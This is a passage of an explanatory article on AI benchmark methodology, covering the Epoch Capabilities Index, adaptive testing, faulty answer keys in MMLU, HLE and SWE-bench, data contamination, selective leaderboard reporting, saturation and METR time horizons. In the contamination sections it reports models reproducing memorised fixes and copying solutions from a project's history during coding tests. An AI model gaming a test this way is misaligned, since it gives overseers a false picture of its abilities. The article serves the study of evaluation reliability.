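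The software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores. The scores of models tested on two benchmarks show which benchmark is harder, so the software can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 120, another has 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 90% on the easier one has an estimated capability of 142, and a model that scores 50% on the harder one has 150. A plain average of the available scores would rank the first model higher.

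Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the test's difficulty.

### Anchors and credible intervals

The benchmark scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with degrees Celsius, the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, so a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one at 130.

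Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range carry little information, because a model that scores 97% on an easy test could be slightly or far above the test's level. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those outside the range.

The original method used the single set of values that best fitted the scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced it with one that produces thousands of plausible sets of values. A model's published ECI is the average of its capability over these sets, and its 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of these capability values. Researchers can compare two models by counting the sets in which each is ahead. If A is ahead of B in 3,400 of 4,000 sets, the probability that A is more capable is 85%,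 given the assumptions of the index. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The new method allows each benchmark to have its own amount of noise. An expected score of μ has a standard deviation of

2 × σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. With a σ of five points on WeirdML, a score of 50% would locate a model's capability to within about 2.5 ECI points (one standard deviation). At 95%, the score itself is less noisy, but the curve is so flat that the uncertainty rises to about 5.7 ECI points. Combining several benchmarks reduces it.

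Perfect scores cause a related problem. The formula reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI changes a score of 100% to 99.9% before fitting. On the WeirdML curve, 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of about 232 and 99% to about 203. A model's scores on other benchmarks make its estimate less extreme, but Tim H (2026) pointed out in November, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that the choice of replacement score still affects the estimate.

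The ECI is also subject to the instability that Zhang and Hardt studied. A new model's results can change the estimated slopes and difficulties, which can in turn change the capability estimates for models that haven't been retested. Epoch AI describes the work as an early attempt at stitching benchmarks together.

### Shorter and adaptive tests

The ECI treats a whole benchmark as if it were one exam question. Applied to individual items, IRT can show which questions are worth asking. The information that an item provides about a model's ability is

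information = slope² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's probability of answering correctly. Information is highest at P = 0.5. With a slope of 1, an item at the model's own level provides 0.25 units. If the item is four units easier, the model will get it right 98% of the time, and the item provides only 0.018 units. It would take about 14 such items to replace the one that matches the model's level. Most of MMLU's questions are now of this kind for leading models.

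An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. The software begins with a question of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and selects the most informative remaining question. Strong models soon get only hard questions. Two models may get different questions, but their ability estimates are on the same scale because each question's difficulty is estimated before the test.

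In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty and slope of each item from earlier models' results, then used adaptive tests to follow new models during training. On MMLU, the adaptive test used fifty times fewer items than a random sample, yet its results were more valid and less noisy. They judged validity by how well a model's result predicted its rank on another benchmark for the same ability. Most of the gain in validity came from using estimated ability instead of accuracy, while choosing items adaptively reduced the noise.

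Giving each model a smaller, different set of questions has drawbacks. A new benchmark has no earlier results from which to estimate the properties of its questions, such as difficulty, so someone has to run the full test on many models first. The estimates may also be wrong for a new kind of model that finds different questions difficult. Because two models answer different questions, a tester can't make a paired comparison of their answers.

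### One ability or several

An index with one number per model works well if models that do better on one benchmark also do better on the rest. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing the scores their formula predicted with the real ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25 it explained 71%.

The prediction errors followed a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimise their models for different things.

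Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores to find the combinations that account for most of the differences between models. The largest component reflected general capability, since models that did well on some benchmarks tended to do well on the rest. The second separated models that were strong on agentic tasks but weaker on vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Claude models were the clearest examples of the first type, so the paper jokingly calls this component "Claudiness".

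A strong general component doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability, because developers improve coding, mathematics and factual knowledge at the same time. Scores in these areas will rise together in any collection of models that runs from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even if the skills are separate. The general component is less useful for choosing between leading models from the same month, which have similar overall levels and differ mainly in their strengths. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which are better for that choice.

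A single scale is harder to justify when the comparison includes people. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles easily and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse, and no single number can produce both results. A four-axis version of the ECI from September 2026 gives every model and every group of people four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and the weighted sum replaces capability in the formula. The axes are named based on the benchmarks that depended most on each: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

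This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single-axis version did. On scientific knowledge, leading models ranked above every human group, including committees of experts. On fluid intelligence, they probably ranked above the average person but below experts.

However, four abilities are much harder to estimate than one. The table of results was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs of the software produced different axes, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The benchmarks that best define the legacy axis had no results from leading models, so the human lead on that axis is over models from 2024 or earlier. There is good evidence that one number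 leaves out real differences between models, but much weaker evidence on how many abilities there are and what to call them.

### Order without distances

The ECI is often used to measure the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Even with a correct ranking, this rate is meaningful only if a unit represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Critics argue that it doesn't, because the size of a unit comes from the S-shaped curve the method assumes.

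Suppose three models score 20%, 50% and 90% on a benchmark. The ECI's logistic curve converts these scores into distances, but statisticians also use other S-shaped curves that approach 0% and 100% at different speeds:

| Curve | From 20% to 50% | From 50% to 90% | Second gap ÷ first gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| Complementary log-log (approaches 100% faster) | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.1 |
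| Log-log (approaches 0% faster) | 0.84 | 1.88 | 2.2 |

The units differ between rows, so only the last column can be compared across rows. The models are in the same order in every row, but the second improvement is about as large as the first under one curve and more than twice as large under another.

Scores from many benchmarks can rule out some curves, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape. That is a strong assumption for tests as different as visual puzzles and software repairs. If the shapes can differ, any stretching of the capability scale that keeps the models in the same order will fit the scores equally well.

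Benchmark designers aim their tests at the models available at the time. Many new reasoning and coding benchmarks appeared in 2024, just as reasoning models did, and the ECI rose faster from that year. This may reflect faster progress, or it may partly reflect a shift in the benchmarks towards what the new models did best.

Ho and colleagues suggest describing distances on their scale by comparing them to the gap between familiar models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. This makes the numbers easier to picture, but it doesn't show that the first half of the jump was as large an improvement as the second.

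Changes to an index that barely affect the ranking of models can still affect calculations that use the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used capability estimates from benchmark scores to calculate how fast the price of AI falls when quality is held constant, and estimated a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have trained on the questions. The ranking hardly changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated price change depends on how far apart the models are, and it changed by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original figure.

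## Faulty questions, leaked questions and tests that become too easy

The methods described so far assume that the answer keys are right, that the models didn't train on the answers, and that the questions are hard enough to distinguish one model from another. Each of these assumptions has failed on widely used benchmarks.

### Wrong keys and unclear questions

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using the original source where they could find it. The experts called a question faulty if its wording or options were unclear, if it had no correct option or more than one, or if the wrong option was marked as correct. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions were faulty. Adjusted for the different sizes of the subjects, the estimated share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark is 6.49%.

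Virology was the worst subject: 57% of its questions were faulty, and 33% had the wrong answer marked as correct. Some faults came from the software that copied the questions. In college chemistry, it sometimes turned part of a long question into option A and dropped option D. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although they mean the same thing.

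On the sound virology questions alone, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to joint first. A change this large could easily be due to chance, because only 43 questions remained and only three points had separated first place from 16th.

Wrong keys do the most damage near the top of the scale. Suppose 6% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. Then

reported score = 0.94 × accuracy on sound questions + 0.06 × rate of matching the wrong keys

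| Model | Accuracy on sound questions | Matches wrong keys | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 94.0% |
| B | 99% | 0% | 93.1% |
| C | 97% | 0% | 91.2% |
| D | 96% | 60% | 93.8% |

Model A never makes a mistake but scores 94% because of the faulty questions. Model C makes three times as many real mistakes as model B, but their reported error rates look fairly similar, at 8.8% and 6.9%. Model D ranks above B because it has memorised much of the answer key, including its errors. The faults hardly affect the gap between weaker models. True accuracies of 60% and 50% would be reported as 56.4% and 47%, which shrinks the gap by only 0.6 points. MMLU's real ceiling is somewhat above 93.5%, because a model can still choose the expected answer to a badly worded question.

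Faulty answer keys also give developers an excuse to ignore real failures, for example by blaming the test when a model gets 3% of easy arithmetic questions wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguity, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. Leading models still failed some of the revised primary school word problems.

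### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) write that a harder test was needed because models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. To make HLE hard, the designers accepted questions only if leading models had failed them.

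Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 90% of the other 950. The filter leaves 95 of those 950, but it keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions rise from 5% of the submissions to about 34% of what remains. Human reviewers have to catch them, but according to The Decoder, HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

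FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and outside experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) that had no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. HLE's own team then had experts recheck a health-related subset and estimated that 18% of the answers were wrong, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The two audits differ partly in how much disagreement they require to count an answer as wrong.

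Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged every question and answer key, leading models attempted each question eight times, and an internal team made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each token, and asked how often the second model accepts a token if both models are identical. The answer key gave less than 100%, on the grounds that different calculation routines on a graphics chip can produce slightly different numbers, but the theoretical answer is exactly 100%.

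The figure of 1,143 repairs overstates the problem because some of them changed only the published explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Where the question or answer key changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. On all the text-only questions, it rose from 33% to 43%. The second gain is about a quarter of the first, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could change a score. The seven models in the results table stayed in the same order after the repairs, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8.

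The models' answers helped the experts find and repair the errors, which creates a risk of circularity. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes one of the seven models, but that model's gain of 8.2 points was among the smaller ones, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it.

In September 2026 HLE's designers launched HLE-Diamond, the version used in the Artificial Analysis index. They cleaned the questions with input from researchers and split them equally between reasoning and knowledge.

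### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the bug. The benchmark software then runs two groups of tests that the model can't read. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass on the old code and must still pass, to check whether the change broke anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

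Project developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix rather than every possible fix. In one task, the reported problem is that a setting called "copy" has no effect. The hidden test passes only if the program prints a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the model can't read.

OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that at least one reviewer found a serious fault in 68.3% of the tasks. The tests might reject a valid solution in 61.1% of them, and the description was too vague in 38.3%. OpenAI and the designers of SWE-bench chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Reviewers thought fewer than one in ten of the 500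 tasks would take an experienced developer over an hour.

The new benchmark became the standard measure of coding ability in release announcements. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI looked at what was left. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them:

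- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a detail of the code that the task never mentioned. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so any solution that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, but it means that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, had serious faults. That is more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as its earlier estimate. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. The leading models were already within three points of that, so their slow progress was weak evidence about whether they were still getting better at coding.

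OpenAI also found that models had trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. To pass the tests for one of them, a solution needs a setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly stated that the project had added such a setting around version 4.1, although the task didn't include that information. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, while other models rated how much the answers revealed. All three reproduced details of the human fixes, and Gemini did so for one task from little more than the task's identification number.

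OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It retracted that recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision found 200 of these tasks broken (27.4%), and engineers in a separate review found 249 (34.1%).

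These figures show that faults can raise scores as well as lower them. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%. The best model scored nearly eight points higher, so it must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete solutions. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

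### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for questions to leak is for a model's training text to include them and their answers. This can happen because public benchmarks are on the web, often in many copies. The fixes for the software problems in SWE-bench are in the projects' public code.

Removing exact copies of benchmark questions from training data doesn't remove every leaked question, because people also translate, paraphrase and discuss them. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a model with only 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on those benchmarks, and ordinary checks for overlapping text didn't detect the reworded questions.

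A model with tools can also find answers during the test. If it has internet access, it can search for the question. In coding tests it may not need the internet, because a copy of a project usually includes the history of its changes, which can contain the human fix. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's retraction because some models copied solutions from this history. Epoch AI turns off internet access for SWE-bench Verified and deletes the history after the date of each bug report. On FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis scans the record of each attempt and gives it zero if the model looked up the solution.

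### How much exposure raises scores

To measure how far a model's score would fall if it couldn't recite answers, researchers need new questions of the same kind, because evidence of recitation doesn't show the size of the drop. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school mathematics problems that was kept private. The problems were written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set.

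Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had partly memorised them. The leading models of 2024 dropped very little, and every model could solve many of the new problems. So contamination had raised some scores by several points, but it didn't account for most of the models' performance.

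Direct evidence is scarcer for current models, and most of it concerns coding. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites the developers' own footnotes. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 mentions signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 reports that its checks flagged some of the problems in three SWE-bench versions. OpenAI's audit also found signs that models do better on tasks they have trained on, but it didn't quantify the advantage, so readers can't simply subtract it from a score.

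Developers can also raise a test score by training on many similar questions, without using any from the test itself. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found that newer base models did better on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. This advantage largely disappeared after all the models received the same extra training on similar questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead in the completion form, but one appeared when the options were listed with letters, as in MMLU.

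The older models had apparently lacked practice with the format more than knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't call this kind of training cheating, and it would be hard to ban. A developer who wants a model to write better code will train it on coding tasks, which improves both the product and the score. But this training makes comparisons misleading when one model has practised and the other hasn't. Giving every model equal practice would be fairer, but outsiders can't do this for most commercial models. The experiment also predates reasoning models.

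### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the voting site LMArena of making this easy for a few large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In one experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site.

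LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that any developer could ask for tests before release, that its policy on this had been public since 2024, and that a company that submits fewer models isn't being treated unfairly. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so a gain there doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

Whether private testing inflates ratings depends on which votes count. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and chance moves each rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. The developer keeps this lucky gain if the site publishes that rating, but loses it if the site counts only votes cast after the release. If the variants do differ, a developer with 27 tries can still find the one voters like best, which is a real advantage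 that would be expensive for a small company to match.

Meta's case was worse, because the version that ranked second on LMArena was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta's approach hadn't matched what it expected from developers, and changed its policy.

Selective reporting also happens outside voting sites. Ganhotra describes an internal coding benchmark on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement included no scores for competitors' models and didn't explain what the tasks were or who had checked them. Readers can't tell how many other internal tests showed a smaller gain.

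### Defences and what they cost

Keeping the questions private is the most direct protection against leaks. AutomationBench-AA, for example, uses 657 unpublished tasks. A private set can also reveal contamination in a public one, since a model that has memorised the public questions will do worse on the private ones. But testing a commercial model still means sending the questions to its developer's servers, and secrecy excludes outsiders who might notice mistakes in the questions.

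FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, most of them secret. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Of the remaining 338, only 12 are public. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

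Designers can instead keep replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench collects new programming problems and records their release dates, so a tester can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ends. But this changes the test. If one model scores 60% on problems from spring and another scores 63% on problems from autumn, the autumn problems may just have been easier. To compare the two fairly, a tester has to run the first model on the autumn problems as well. Someone also has to write and check the new questions, and frequent replacement would be very expensive for tasks like FrontierCode's, which took over 40 hours each.

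Overlap checks are a relatively easy way to find leaked questions. A developer searches the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark, then removes the matching text or reports a separate score without the affected questions. Some benchmark designers put a unique marker, called a canary string, in their files to make this filtering easier. These checks miss paraphrases. Outsiders don't have the training data, so only the developer can run the checks, and the developer has little commercial reason to search thoroughly.

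Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail. It would list what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests depend on, and what the testers did about leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the audit trail would also include a second score for that part. OpenAI's two audits fall short because OpenAI published the overall findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without the broken tasks. Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, published their verdict on each HLE question.

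Audits take a lot of skilled work. In the SWE-Bench Pro review, five engineers checked each of 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 separate reviews. Publishing an audit's details can also reveal answers. A reasonable compromise is to keep most questions private, let outside experts audit them in confidence, and publish the error rates and corrected scores. Readers must still trust the auditors, but this requires much less trust than a private benchmark that no outsider has checked.

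### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Models went from failing almost all of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, to solving almost all of it in 18 months. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. HLE-Diamond is also close to saturation, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 80.2%, though the original HLE was supposed to stay difficult for years.

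When a model already scores close to 100%, even a large improvement barely changes its score. A model that halves its errors gains 25 points if it started at 50%, but only 2.1 points if it started at 95.8%. If a benchmark has faulty tasks, scores level off below 100%, as they did on SWE-bench Verified at a little over 80%.

A stricter scoring rule can make an easy test useful again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. When a model had to succeed consistently across four closely related prompts, the top five's average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop comes from requiring four successes, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time would pass four independent attempts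 only 89% of the time. But the stricter rule spread the five models over 12 percentage points instead of two, and it is closer to what a user needs when a task should never fail.

Another option is to remove the questions that models have solved. CritPt v2, a physics benchmark, has 70 problems. Artificial Analysis drops the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts and uses the other 40 in its index. A model that solves all 30 easy problems and 20 of the hard ones scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset. The subset leaves more room for improvement, but like HLE's original filter, this method tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. If two of the 70 problems had wrong keys, both would probably remain, and their share would rise from about 3% to 5%.

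Correcting or replacing a test breaks the trend line. If a chart switched from the original HLE to HLE-Verified, scores would jump by about 8 to 12 points even though the models hadn't changed. Switching to a harder test would lower scores just as artificially. Keeping the old test can also mislead readers, because scores level off as models approach the maximum score, and this may look like a slowdown in progress.

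Researchers link two tests by running the same models on both. When Epoch AI upgraded its version of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it retested key models and left the older results out of its default chart. Retesting costs money, and developers eventually withdraw old models from sale, so the set of models with results on both tests is often small. The Epoch Capabilities Index also relies on this kind of overlap. Saturated tests add little to the index because their scores give almost no information about how far apart the best models are.

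## How long-horizon task evaluations measure differently

Each step in a long-horizon task evaluation changes what the model has to deal with afterwards, whereas a mistake on one question in a static benchmark has no effect on the next. To repair an online shop that charges some customers twice, a model might read twenty files, run the program, settle on a cause, edit the code and test the result. If it settles on the wrong cause early on, the rest of its work may be useless.

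### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change a static benchmark score, but it takes the model from failing most 100-step tasks to completing nine in ten.

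Real agents do better than this formula suggests because they can notice and repair mistakes. For example, a program that crashes after an edit clearly signals an error to the model. If the model repairs four out of five errors, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%.

Errors can also cause further errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate of later steps for models that don't reason before answering. Qwen3 with reasoning on stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn. A model that reconsiders its work may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. The paper therefore recommends that testers count both the errors a model fixes and the right answers it spoils, neither of which a pass-or-fail score shows.

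### METR's method

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, publishes the best-known long-horizon results. It reports a time horizon for each model and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes. A fourth person who gives up after two hours doesn't count. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

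METR then connects the model to a scaffold, tries it on a small set of practice tasks, and runs it six times on each task in the real suite. Each run ends in success or failure.

Next, software fits a curve that predicts success from task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. The software fits α and β to the successes and failures. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight, so a task from a family of nine counts a third as much as a task unlike any other.

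Suppose the result for an invented model is α = 4.9 and β = 0.7. The curve then predicts:

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 97% |
| 16 minutes | 89% |
| 64 minutes | 67% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 33% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 11% |

At p = 0.5 the left side of the formula is zero, so log₂(t) = 4.9 ÷ 0.7 = 7, and the 50% time horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At p = 0.8 the left side is log(4), or 1.39. This gives log₂(t) = (4.9 − 1.39) ÷ 0.7 = 5.0, so the 80% time horizon is about 32 minutes.

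The two horizons come from one curve with only two parameters, so they aren't separate measurements. METR (2026) notes that if a model improves only on long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

### What a time horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

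A task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complex system is a single task, because each repair may reveal a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

METR times people who are new to the project, so a measured time of two hours is closer to what a new employee or freelancer would need than to what someone who knows the code would need.

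### Ord's constant failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the decline in success on longer tasks. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as with radioactive decay:

success = 0.5^(t/h)

The half-life h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. The formula gives the horizon at any level of reliability. The 80% horizon is 0.32 × h, or 39 minutes here, and the 99% horizon is under two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

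According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a constant hazard rate explained METR's original data well. For example, *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula, which assumes a constant hazard rate, would give an 80% horizon of 18 minutes based on the 55-minute figure.

Later analyses fitted a more flexible Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. One analysis found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

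Zhao shows that the curves can't support this conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The failure rate within each task is constant.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Single constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
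| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 8% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than a single constant failure rate would predict. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones, so someone who had only the averages would wrongly think that the agent fails less often as it goes on.

Running each task more than once helps tell these explanations apart. If all two-hour tasks were alike, an agent with a 45% success rate would succeed twice in a row on 20% of them. With the mixture in the table, it would do so on 36%. Zhao cites a concurrent analysis that used METR's repeated runs in this way. It found that failure rates rise during a task, the opposite of Ord's later view. But that analysis assumes the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which METR's data can't confirm.

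Treating a long task as a short one that continues also ignores how the extra length can affect the early steps. Zhao tested two open reasoning models on tasks whose steps software could check individually. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same early steps when the task had twice as many steps. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. Ord's formula is therefore useful for a rough conversion between horizons, but nobody has established how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task.

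### Longer tasks and the November 2026 update

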